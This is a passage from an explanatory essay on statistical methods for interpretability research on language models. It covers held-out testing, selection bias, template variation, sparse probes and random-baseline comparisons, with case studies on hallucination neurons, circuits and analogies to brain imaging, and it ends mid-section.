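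The ten lists also look more stable than they are, because any two rounds share eight of the nine parts of the data used for selection. If no unit had an effect, the top 1% from two rounds would still share about half their units. Lists from two separate halves of the data would share only about 1% of their units, so separate halves are a better test of stability.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to check theory-of-mind localizers in 20 models. In each round, they selected units using 90% of the stories, then ran a t-test to see whether those units still distinguished the two kinds of story in the other 10%. If there were no real difference, about one round in 20 would pass the t-test by chance.

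The localizers for moral intent, for beliefs in economic games, and for all the stories combined passed at least nine of the ten rounds. The localizers for hidden beliefs and for communicative intent, such as irony and deception, passed at least eight. Stricter versions of those two, which scored each unit by its weakest contrast between a target and a control condition, passed five to seven. A coding error left out one other strict localizer.

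All these rates are far above chance, and the lower ones may partly reflect the use of only ten stories per condition in each round. However, the t-test was two-sided, so a round could also pass if the difference had reversed. GPT-5 wrote all the stories from a few examples, and they all used the same prompt format, so the test gives little evidence about stories from other sources.

A reproducible response also did not guarantee that the units mattered for performance. The moral-intent localizer had one of the highest pass rates, but ablating its units hurt theory-of-mind performance no more than ablating the least responsive units. The hidden-beliefs localizer had a slightly lower pass rate, yet ablating its units did hurt performance more than ablating the least responsive ones.

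A unit can also differ significantly on held-out data and still predict poorly. *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience* (Bzdok, 2016) describes significance testing and prediction of new data as separate traditions that permit different conclusions. A unit with a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations will differ significantly on held-out data if there are enough prompts, but someone guessing the kind of prompt from that unit alone would be right only about 54% of the time.

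### What splitting costs

Splitting the data reduces statistical power because each step uses only part of it. But the researcher then tests fewer units, so the correction for multiple comparisons can be milder, which recovers some of the lost power.

Suppose one of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons has a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations and very few others have any. A researcher could test every neuron on all the prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for 348,160 tests, or use half the prompts to pick the top 0.1% and the other half to test those 348 neurons, correcting for only 348 tests. The table shows the chance of detecting the neuron with each method.

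| Prompts of each kind | Test all neurons on all prompts | Select on half, test on half |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 55% | 44% |
| 480 | 99% | 96% |

In brain imaging, moving from the top row to the bottom one would mean doubling each person's time in the scanner. For an LLM, it means running another 480 short prompts, which takes very little time, although writing 480 prompts that really differ from the existing ones is harder. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, the split also gives an unbiased estimate of the effect in the neurons it tests.

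### A study that kept its prompts apart

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used separate prompts for each step of their main analysis. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. A fully trained model usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For a period early in training, Pythia models assign a higher probability to the repeated name, "John". At its lowest point, the model with 160 million parameters gave the correct name the higher probability on only 32% of prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

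To find attention heads that contributed to this, Dahiya and Blondin took four steps:

1. They replaced the output of each of the 144 heads in turn on a selection set. They kept the 21 heads whose replacement made the right name more likely and also improved its score relative to the stronger of two rivals, the repeated name and a name not in the prompt.
2. They ranked these heads on separate validation prompts and froze the list, which still contained all 21.
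3. They divided the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups with nothing in common. They used one group to calculate each head's average output on prompts without a repeated name.
4. On the other group, they replaced the outputs of all 21 heads with those averages and measured how the model's preference changed.

They measured preference in logits, the scores a model computes for possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. On the main set of prompts, the right name's logit was 0.75 lower than the repeated name's. Replacing the 21 heads on the held-out prompts raised the right name's logit by 0.80 relative to the repeated name's. The same procedure gave smaller improvements of 0.18 to 0.38 in three other models.

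The lowest point in training is also selected, because it is the worst of many saved copies. Measuring it on the prompts used to find it could exaggerate how bad it was. Dahiya and Blondin therefore repeated the search with one set of names, tested the result with another, and arrived at the same copy.

One of their estimates lacks this protection. They looked for the head that did most to suppress the repeated name at the end of training, and picked the one whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. The reduction was 2.66. They acknowledge that selecting the head this way affects that number, although the inflation is probably small for such a large effect. They also tested the head by copying its final weights into the early model, which closed 35% of the gap between the early and final logit differences.

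### What is the sample?

Dahiya and Blondin had 192 held-out items per model, but only three or four groups of sentence templates. Prompts from one template are not independent, because they share wording and may share its quirks. Dahiya and Blondin therefore calculated uncertainty in two ways, first by resampling items as though they were independent, and then by resampling templates before resampling the items within them. The table shows the change in the right name's lead over the stronger of its two rivals, with 95% intervals.

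| Model | Change | Items resampled | Templates, then items resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.50 | 0.35 to 0.66 | 0.21 to 0.85 |
| Pythia 160M, trained separately | +0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Pythia 410M | +0.23 | 0.15 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.35 |
| Pythia 1B | +0.14 | 0.07 to 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.40 |

Two of the four intervals include zero once the templates count as part of the sample. Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because three or four templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary.

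With $T$ templates and $n$ prompts from each, the standard error of an average effect is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Tn}},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between templates and $\sigma_P$ the standard deviation between prompts from the same template. Suppose the effect of an ablation varies by 0.3 between templates and by 1 between prompts:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error |
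|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 0.150 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.033 |

With four templates, adding another 99,000 prompts makes almost no difference. A researcher who treated the 1,000 prompts in the top row as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.033. They would then get a significant result about two-thirds of the time, even if the average effect across all possible templates were zero.

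Neuroimaging researchers call this the choice between fixed and random effects. If they scan 12 people and treat them as fixed, the result applies only to those 12. To generalise to other people, they have to treat the 12 as a random sample and include the variation between people in the standard error. In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark pointed out that researchers often treated people as a random sample but not words. They would test a few dozen words and draw conclusions about a whole language, a mistake Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

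Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that the usual tests, which treated either the people or the words as a random sample but not both, could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended in extreme cases.

Brain imaging had the same problem decades later. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) argued that no fMRI analyses modelled variation between stimuli in a way that let researchers generalise, so the conclusions strictly applied only to the exact faces or words in each study. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* treated eight movies as a random sample when linking brain activity to behaviour. A few brain regions showed consistent links, but most effects were specific to particular movies.

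For a neural network, the right sample depends on the claim:

| To generalise to | The held-out test needs new |
|---|---|
| Other places where a unit is active | Tokens |
| Other prompts built in the same way | Prompts |
| Other ways of wording the task | Templates |
| The task in general | Datasets from other sources |
| Language models in general | Trained networks |

A random split of one dataset supports only the narrower claims. The SAE latent in GPT-2 small that responded to "the keys" would probably have passed a held-out test, because that phrase would have appeared in both halves. The neurons that predict hallucinations on one set of questions may also differ from those selected on another.

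Noël describes how findings can replicate within a small dataset but fail with more data. Several explanations for differences between SAE dictionaries were significant with 96 sequences of text and replicated across subsets of those sequences, but none held up with 384 sequences.

The same study shows why the sample of tokens can matter. Researchers usually ablate a latent at the token where it is most active, but that token was rarely the same in any two of Noël's dictionaries. The tokens matched 13.9% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, against about 3.5% expected by chance, and 11.3% of the time in Gemma-3-1B.

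Noël then measured how much of the variation in ablation effects came from differences between dictionaries on particular latents. With each dictionary's own top tokens, the share was 7.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. With the same tokens for every dictionary, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Another rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so the exact figure for Gemma-3-1B depends on the rule. Variation between tokens for the same latent was much larger, at 67.4% of the total.

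Adding more text made the top tokens agree less, because each latent was active in more places. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536. New documents would not fix this if the researcher again measured each latent at its top token. Measuring at several tokens and reporting the spread would at least reveal the problem.

Networks also vary from one training run to the next. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks classified images about equally well, but their internal representations differed substantially. A result from one network can therefore support a claim about that network, but for any broader claim it is a sample of one, however many prompts the researcher uses.

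Dahiya and Blondin tested part of their account on nine more versions of the 160-million-parameter model, with different random seeds, orders of training data or starting weights. All nine went through a phase of preferring the repeated name. The researchers did not repeat the full search for attention heads in these models, so the evidence is stronger for the behaviour than for the heads.

### Looking at the test set more than once

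Held-out data no longer provide an independent test once researchers use the results to revise their methods. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), addresses this with a private test set. It compares methods for finding the parts of a language model that perform a task or represent a concept. Researchers use public data to select components, tune their methods and run practice tests, then submit their selections for scoring on data they cannot see. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the private prompts use names, objects and templates that do not appear in the public ones.

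Even a private test set can give inflated scores if researchers keep submitting new versions of a method and report the best result. The benchmark's private sets range from 10,000 prompts for the Mary and John task to 50 for a set of multiple-choice questions. Suppose 20 methods would all score 80% with unlimited data. The best of them would score about 90% by luck on 50 questions, but less than 81% on 10,000.

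Researchers can also get false positives by adding prompts until the result becomes significant. If there is no effect and they test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers a way to check results repeatedly without increasing the error rate. Asiaee, its author, begins by having researchers state exactly what they are averaging. In one experiment, the score is how much of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name returns when researchers restore the normal activations of certain attention heads:

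$$Y = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{normal} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Each term is the difference between the two names' logits. "Corrupted" refers to a run on an altered prompt, and "patched" to the same run with the heads restored. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. The target is the average score over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size fixed in advance. The new method uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, however long the researcher keeps sampling. The researcher can build one by dividing the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes. With 2,000 prompts, this widens a simple interval from about ±0.03 to ±0.07.

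A more efficient version uses the same betting idea as e-values. For each possible average $m$, a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against $m$ has, after $n$ prompts,

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)\bigr),$$

where $Y_t$ is the score on prompt $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is a bet based only on earlier prompts. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The researcher therefore rules out every $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

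With 2,000 prompts, this gave intervals of about ±0.005. For a set of 13 attention heads with an average recovery of 0.97, it took 102 prompts to show that the true average was at least 0.90. The simpler confidence sequence needed 1,875.

Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those results less weight in the average. This helps find failures but can slow the confirmation of a good result. In one test, it raised the number of samples needed from 64 to 131.

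The guarantee applies to one average chosen in advance and requires independent draws from the stated distribution, which reusing the same 50 questions does not provide. Changing the distribution can greatly change the result. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a digit-recognition network by replacing some of its activations with values from another image and making the matching replacements in the original network. The two networks gave the same answer 98% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 56% when the chance was 50%.

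### Correcting for selection without a split

Selective inference uses the same data for selection and testing, but adjusts the test for the selection. Suppose a researcher keeps units with a z-score above 2.33, which 1% of units with no effect would exceed. Among such units, the relevant question is how often a selected one would score as high as $z$:

$$p = \frac{P(Z \ge z)}{P(Z \ge 2.33)}.$$

A unit with z = 3 has an ordinary one-sided p-value of 0.00135, and this adjustment raises it to 0.135. For z = 4, the adjusted value is 0.003. Statisticians have derived similar adjustments for some sparse linear models, where the data determine which weights are nonzero.

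This can be more powerful than splitting. Take a unit with a true difference of 0.37 standard deviations and 240 prompts of each kind, which gives an expected z-score of about 4. Selective inference would select the unit and find it significant at the 5% level about 76% of the time. Selecting on half the prompts and testing on the other half would succeed about 61% of the time. With twice as many prompts, though, the split would succeed about 94% of the time. (None of these figures includes a correction for testing several selected units.)

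Selective inference also requires an exact description of the selection rule and a good model of the noise. A researcher who browsed the highest-scoring latents and chose one that looked interesting can't state that rule exactly. When a score barely passes the cutoff, the adjusted confidence interval can be extremely wide. Since new prompts are usually easy to get, splitting the data is often simpler for LLMs. Selective inference is more useful when the data are hard to replace, such as a small set of stimuli that neuroscientists have already validated in people.

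## Would other units have served as well?

A held-out test can show that ten neurons predict hallucinations in new answers, but not that ten other neurons would have done worse. To show that units predict a behaviour, researchers need to compare the predictions with guessing, and to show that units affect it, they need to compare the altered network with the intact one. Showing that other units would not have served as well requires a comparison with those units, which many studies make weakly or not at all.

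The difference matters to someone who deletes ten neurons to stop hallucinations, because other neurons carrying the same signal could make the deletion useless. Someone who only watches the ten neurons for signs of hallucination doesn't need to know whether another ten would work too.

### How a sparse probe chooses between near-copies

Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation. A probe's prediction then depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 1, the sparse probe's penalty (called L1) is the same whether A has all the weight (1 + 0) or they share it (0.5 + 0.5), so both solutions have the same training loss. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead, so it is 1 if A has all the weight but only 0.5 (0.25 + 0.25) if they share it equally. Training with an L2 penalty therefore splits the weight evenly between them.

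Real neurons are rarely identical, so suppose A and B have a correlation of $\rho = 0.97$. In a linear probe that minimises half the mean squared error plus the L1 penalty, with all variables on the same scale, B gets no weight if

$$r_B \le \rho\, r_A + (1-\rho)\lambda,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the neurons' correlations with the label, $r_A$ is the larger, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $r_A = 0.300$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the limit is 0.2985. A neuron with a correlation of 0.298 gets nothing.

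With 2,000 prompts, the difference between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.0055, so chance can easily determine which neuron has the higher sample correlation. If both have a true correlation of 0.3, the probe will keep only A in about 40% of samples, only B in another 40%, and both in most of the rest.

If 20 neurons are near-copies of each other, an L1 probe might keep one or two, while an L2 probe gives each about a twentieth of the weight. In a ranking by L2 weight, all 20 might then fall below a single neuron with a weaker link to the label. Zou and Hastie described this problem with L1 in 2005 and proposed the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and tends to keep or drop correlated variables together.

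### The original claim about hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues used an L1 probe to find their hallucination neurons. They asked six models each trivia question ten times, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the words containing the answer. They then trained the probe to separate wrong answers from right ones and from the surrounding text, and kept the neurons with positive weights. These were between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

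For comparison, they trained probes on equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the share of answers the probes classified correctly, averaged over the six models.

| Questions | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Web searches | 68.8% | 57.2% |
| Biomedical | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| Things that do not exist | 80.9% | 62.3% |

The selected neurons did better than random neurons in every model and on every set of questions, except for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that do not exist. But random neurons are a weak baseline, because a few dozen drawn from hundreds of thousands could miss the useful ones even if thousands of other small sets would work as well as the selected one. A harder test would remove the selected neurons from the data, train a second probe on the rest, and measure how much accuracy falls.

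Gao and colleagues also multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged, and comply with harmful requests. Their main results for these interventions don't include a comparison with random neurons, so they can't show how much of the change depended on which neurons were selected.

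They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the neurons suppressed. So if the model still does well on trivia after suppression, that is partly because they chose the penalty to have that effect.

### Five checks on the list

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and the related medical model MedGemma 4B. On held-out answers, the Gemma probes had an AUROC of 0.811 for trivia, 0.974 for biomedical questions and 0.628 for web searches. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. The selected neurons predict hallucinations, though only modestly for web searches.

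The researchers then proposed five diagnostics for any claim of this kind:

1. Check whether each selected neuron has a correlation above 0.7, in either direction, with a neuron the probe left out.
2. Repeat the selection on bootstrap samples, which are new datasets drawn from the original with replacement, and compare the lists.
3. Train an L2 probe, take the same number of top-ranked neurons, and compare them with the L1 list.
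4. Compare the effect of suppressing the selected neurons with that of suppressing random ones from the same layers.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models.

The table gives the results of the first three for Gemma. The trivia row comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Questions | Neurons selected | With a close partner left out | Jaccard similarity between bootstrap lists | Also on the L2 list |
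|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close partner (a correlation above 0.7) that the probe left out. This fits the account of L1 probes above, but two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so such a partner might be a poor substitute. The most correlated pair the researchers found, at 0.973, shares 95% of its variance. It would also help to know how many ordinary neurons have a partner above 0.7. With 348,160 neurons to choose from, perhaps most do, in which case the first check would flag almost any list.

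In the bootstrap results, a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 between two lists of ten neurons means that they share six or seven, while random lists would almost never share any. The probe repeatedly selects some of the same neurons, but the rest of the list depends on the sample. The researchers set 0.7 as the minimum for a stable list, and describe their thresholds as practical guidelines.

The most direct evidence that other units can work, though less well, comes from testing probes from one dataset on another. The web-search and biomedical probes had no neurons in common, yet the web-search probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.969 for the biomedical probe.

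Probes transferred much less well in a broader study. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes on general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code in five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain used for training and 0.563 in the others. One probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it tended to rank correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones.

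Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence that different domains involve different hallucination neurons. Some probes may instead have learned to recognise a type of answer, because Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even in tasks that only ask for a category. If a model answers "yes" too often, most of its errors are "yes" answers, and a probe can score well by detecting "yes". That probe would then do poorly, or even worse than chance, on a task where the model answers "no" too often.

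### Does suppressing them do more than suppressing others?

For the fourth diagnostic, the researchers set the selected neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 500 questions, using five random seeds.

| Model and questions | No intervention | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

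The researchers conclude that the effects go beyond those of random neurons, but they did not report a test of selected against random neurons. Their p-values, p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma, come from comparing suppression with no intervention. They used McNemar's test, which checks whether, among the questions that changed between right and wrong, more changed in one direction than the other.

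In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8. If suppressing random neurons can change accuracy that much, a drop of 0.9 points is not good evidence that the selected neurons are special.

The p-values may also be too small. A loss of 2.4 points on 500 questions is 12 answers, which would give p < 0.001 only if no answer changed from wrong to right. The researchers probably pooled the five seeds. If all five used the same questions, the test counted each question five times.

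Accuracy is also an awkward measure of hallucination here because the scoring counted refusals as wrong. A model's score would not improve if it replaced a false answer with "I don't know", and replacing a correct answer with a refusal would count as an error.

*Readable but Not Controllable* compared steering selected neurons with steering random ones in four models answering medical questions. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on the study's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.019. Steering random neurons changed it by 0.008, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.010. Both intervals are above zero, so a comparison with the unsteered model alone would make both sets look important. The difference between the two effects was 0.0042, with an interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. The selected neurons may have a slightly larger effect, but the data do not establish this.

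None of the study's 16 comparisons, one for each combination of model and dataset, was significant after correction. Some had little chance of reaching significance because their test sets contained fewer than 50 hallucinated answers.

The same study found that selection mattered for detection only when the probe used few neurons. Selected neurons did better than random ones in sets of fewer than about 50, but there was little difference once the probe used about 300 neurons from one layer. In BioMistral, a probe with 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.807, while one with the whole layer had 0.769, probably because the extra neurons made overfitting easier.

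Vaddi and Vaddi also zeroed the neurons they had selected in three models. The hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and zeroing random neurons barely changed it.

### What a fair random comparison would need

A test of whether the selected set does more than a random one could work like this:

1. Draw at least 19 random sets, and preferably several hundred, with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set.
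2. Match the neurons by how much they usually contribute to their layer's output. Otherwise, the selected set may do more damage only because its neurons are more active.
3. Suppress each set on the same questions, with the same seeds.
4. Count how many random sets have an effect at least as large as the selected set's, and calculate p as in a permutation test.

The number of questions matters too. Suppose the true difference in accuracy between intervening on the selected set and on a random set is one percentage point, and 10% of the questions are answered correctly under only one of the two interventions. A researcher would need about 7,800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even when comparing the selected set with just one random set.

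The researcher could also train probes on shuffled labels and suppress the neurons those probes select, because the original probe may favour certain neurons regardless of the labels.

These comparisons still don't show that the selected neurons matter more than their near-copies. A test of that should draw its random sets from neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* describes this control but leaves it for future work. If the near-copies have the same effect, the evidence supports a claim about the whole correlated group, not the selected neurons specifically.

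If neither set has much effect, the near-copies may be compensating for one another. Suppressing the whole group at once would test this, with random groups of the same size for comparison.

### Editing at random places

Comparing a selected set with random sets can still mislead if the intervention method favours the selected set. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using a technique for making a model more truthful. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

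The standard edit adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average activation for false answers to its average for true ones. Wang and Veitch scored the resulting answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two averages, so a model could not do well by refusing to answer. They then repeated the edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads scored far higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

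But the probes and the edits both used the difference between activations for true and false answers. A head where that difference is clear gets a high probe score and a good edit vector. The random heads may have done worse because this method gave them poor edit vectors.

To separate the two explanations, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They trained each edit on pairs of true and false answers to make the true ones more likely. Editing the selected heads this way worked about as well as tuning all the heads, but editing the random heads often worked just as well.

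They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the model with all the heads tuned, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the 24 are typical, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would do as well, but a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 70 to 430.

Each of these edits changed the output of a single head, but its strength depended on the activations of all 32 heads in the layer, so information from other heads could affect when the edit acted. Training an edit can also create a way to control the model that the original model did not use. The experiment shows that successful editing is poor evidence of where a behaviour normally comes from, but it has less bearing on ablation, which removes something the network already computes.

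The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

### Circuits that recur but are not specific

Units that beat random sets may matter for every task, so the comparison doesn't show that they are specific to one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this specificity in circuits, which are sets of connected components that supposedly carry out a task together. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, school science questions and the sentences about Mary and John.

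For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers ranked the model's components by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The components that appeared in at least half of these lists formed the task's circuit. The researchers built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, and another from individual neurons. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts.

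The table gives results for two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both are faster approximations of activation patching.

| | Heads and blocks: EAP-IG / RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG / RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

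For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and blocks did more damage than removing a random set with the same mix of components. But removing another task's circuit often did nearly as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen of these were feedforward blocks, which probably perform general computations used in every task.

The neuron circuits were much more specific, but most neurons that ranked highly for one prompt did not consistently rank highly for others. Removing the few that did recur usually hurt accuracy much more than removing random neurons. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, because each list came from a single prompt and its altered version. SAE latents, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

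The lists also depended heavily on the ranking method. For heads and blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56, so switching methods changed the list more than switching tasks did. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a similarity of only 0.16, but circuits for different tasks usually had almost nothing in common.

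### Seventy teams and one dataset

Brain imaging researchers have tested how much the choice of analysis matters by giving many teams the same data. In the best-known example, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses, all fixed in advance. The data came from 108 people making decisions about risk, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which later reanalysed maps from 55 of the teams. For each hypothesis, the teams answered yes or no to whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to a feature of the task.

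No two teams used the same sequence of steps, and not all reached the same conclusions. But the maps that Taylor and colleagues revisited suggest that much of the disagreement came from the cutoffs. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) point out that such studies had mostly demonstrated the problem without identifying practices that would solve it.

The studies of hallucination neurons also reached different conclusions, but they used different models, questions and definitions of hallucination, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the analysis. In an interpretability version of the fMRI project, every team would receive the same model, prompts and labels, and would submit a list of neurons and answers to a few questions fixed in advance. Because the model would still be available afterwards, the organisers could test all the lists with the same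 interventions on new prompts.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller conflict of this kind. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave contradictory explanations of how a small neural network performs group operations, which generalise ordinary arithmetic. Both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that each was partly right, but that differences in method had prevented a direct comparison of the results. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could record replications, failed experiments and criticisms after a paper appears. Researchers could then use these records to develop shared standards for checking such claims.

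## Where does the comparison with brain imaging stop helping?

A neural network is far easier to measure than a brain. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, read the strength of every connection, and change or remove any part of the network. These advantages make some lessons from brain imaging less relevant to networks, but researchers still need good statistics. Even good statistics cannot catch every mistake in the study of brains or networks.

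### What changes when every unit is readable

A unit's activation on a given prompt is a fixed number. If a claim covers only the 480 stimuli of the language localizer, the researcher can compare the unit's average activations in the two conditions, and a p-value adds nothing. Statistical tests matter once the claim extends to other prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network's computations as fixed and only its inputs as random.

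One warning from fMRI loses most of its force here. Vul and colleagues distrusted correlations above about 0.74 because noisy measurements should not correlate more strongly than that. Activations have no measurement noise, so a correlation of 0.95 between a neuron and the length of the prompt may be perfectly genuine. (There is still a ceiling if the other variable is noisy, such as a person's rating of the text.)

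Data are easier to collect from neural networks than from brains, so low statistical power is harder to excuse. Some things remain scarce, though, such as carefully written stories about false beliefs, examples of a rare behaviour, and separately trained networks. When text is plentiful, the more common problem is that nearly every unit becomes statistically significant.

Brain imaging researchers also use location. Neighbouring voxels share blood vessels and often have similar functions, so a cluster of active voxels is more convincing than the same number scattered around the brain. In most neural networks, a neuron's position in its layer means nothing, because shuffling the neurons in a feedforward block along with their connections would not change the network's outputs. Cluster tests make sense only for networks whose units have real positions, such as TopoLM or image networks in which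 each unit covers one part of the picture.

Because a neural network's units have no spatial positions, researchers can't choose a region in advance by anatomy, as they can in the brain. They can choose a layer or an attention head, but neuron 512 in one network has no natural counterpart in another network trained from different starting weights. They could group units whose activations are correlated, but the groups would depend on the prompts used to form them.

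Researchers can all study the same artificial network, whereas neuroscientists usually lose access to a neuron soon after recording it. Olah gives the example of a car-detecting neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that other researchers know by its number. Shared access makes it much easier to check a published claim about a unit, but it also encourages researchers to keep returning to a few familiar networks, such as GPT-2 small. Repeated studies of GPT-2 small don't show whether a finding holds in other networks.

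In some networks, researchers may not need to select units at all. By Olah's count, the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. A team can look at all 1,000, but not at all 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B.

### Do these advantages make the warnings unimportant?

One could argue that the comparison stops helping because results about neural networks are easier to check. The inflated correlations in social neuroscience came from noisy scans of small groups of people, and neuroscientists could rarely switch off part of a volunteer's brain to see whether it mattered. A researcher who doubts a result about an artificial neuron can run 10,000 new prompts or ablate the neuron, so a false positive should not last long.

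Researchers can check whether units in a neural network matter by removing them, and sometimes the result is so decisive that the statistics hardly matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for example, found that removing the language units did far more damage than removing random ones, a difference large enough that correcting for multiple comparisons would not change how anyone reads the result.

But researchers often skip the check or do it badly. Some of the studies above tested neurons on the same sentences used to select them, used only ten stories per condition, or compared an ablated model with the intact one but not with random ablations. Even a well-run ablation overestimates the effect if the researcher picks the largest effect out of many.

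Easy access can even make the multiple comparisons problem worse, because someone studying an LLM can search another layer or set of latents the same afternoon, whereas scanning another salmon would have cost money. Researchers can make the errors of brain imaging just as easily when studying a network, though they can correct them with much less effort.

Olah describes separating correlation from causation as one of the "thorniest issues" in the work, even with good access to the network. A neuron that seems to detect dog heads may respond only to an ear, to the way fur parts, or to something that tends to appear alongside dogs. To check this in an image network, researchers can start from random noise and adjust the picture until the neuron responds strongly. If the result is a complete dog head, the neuron probably detects more than an ear. This method is harder to use with text because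 words, unlike pixels, can't be changed in tiny steps.

### Why observed activations do not fix the effect of an intervention

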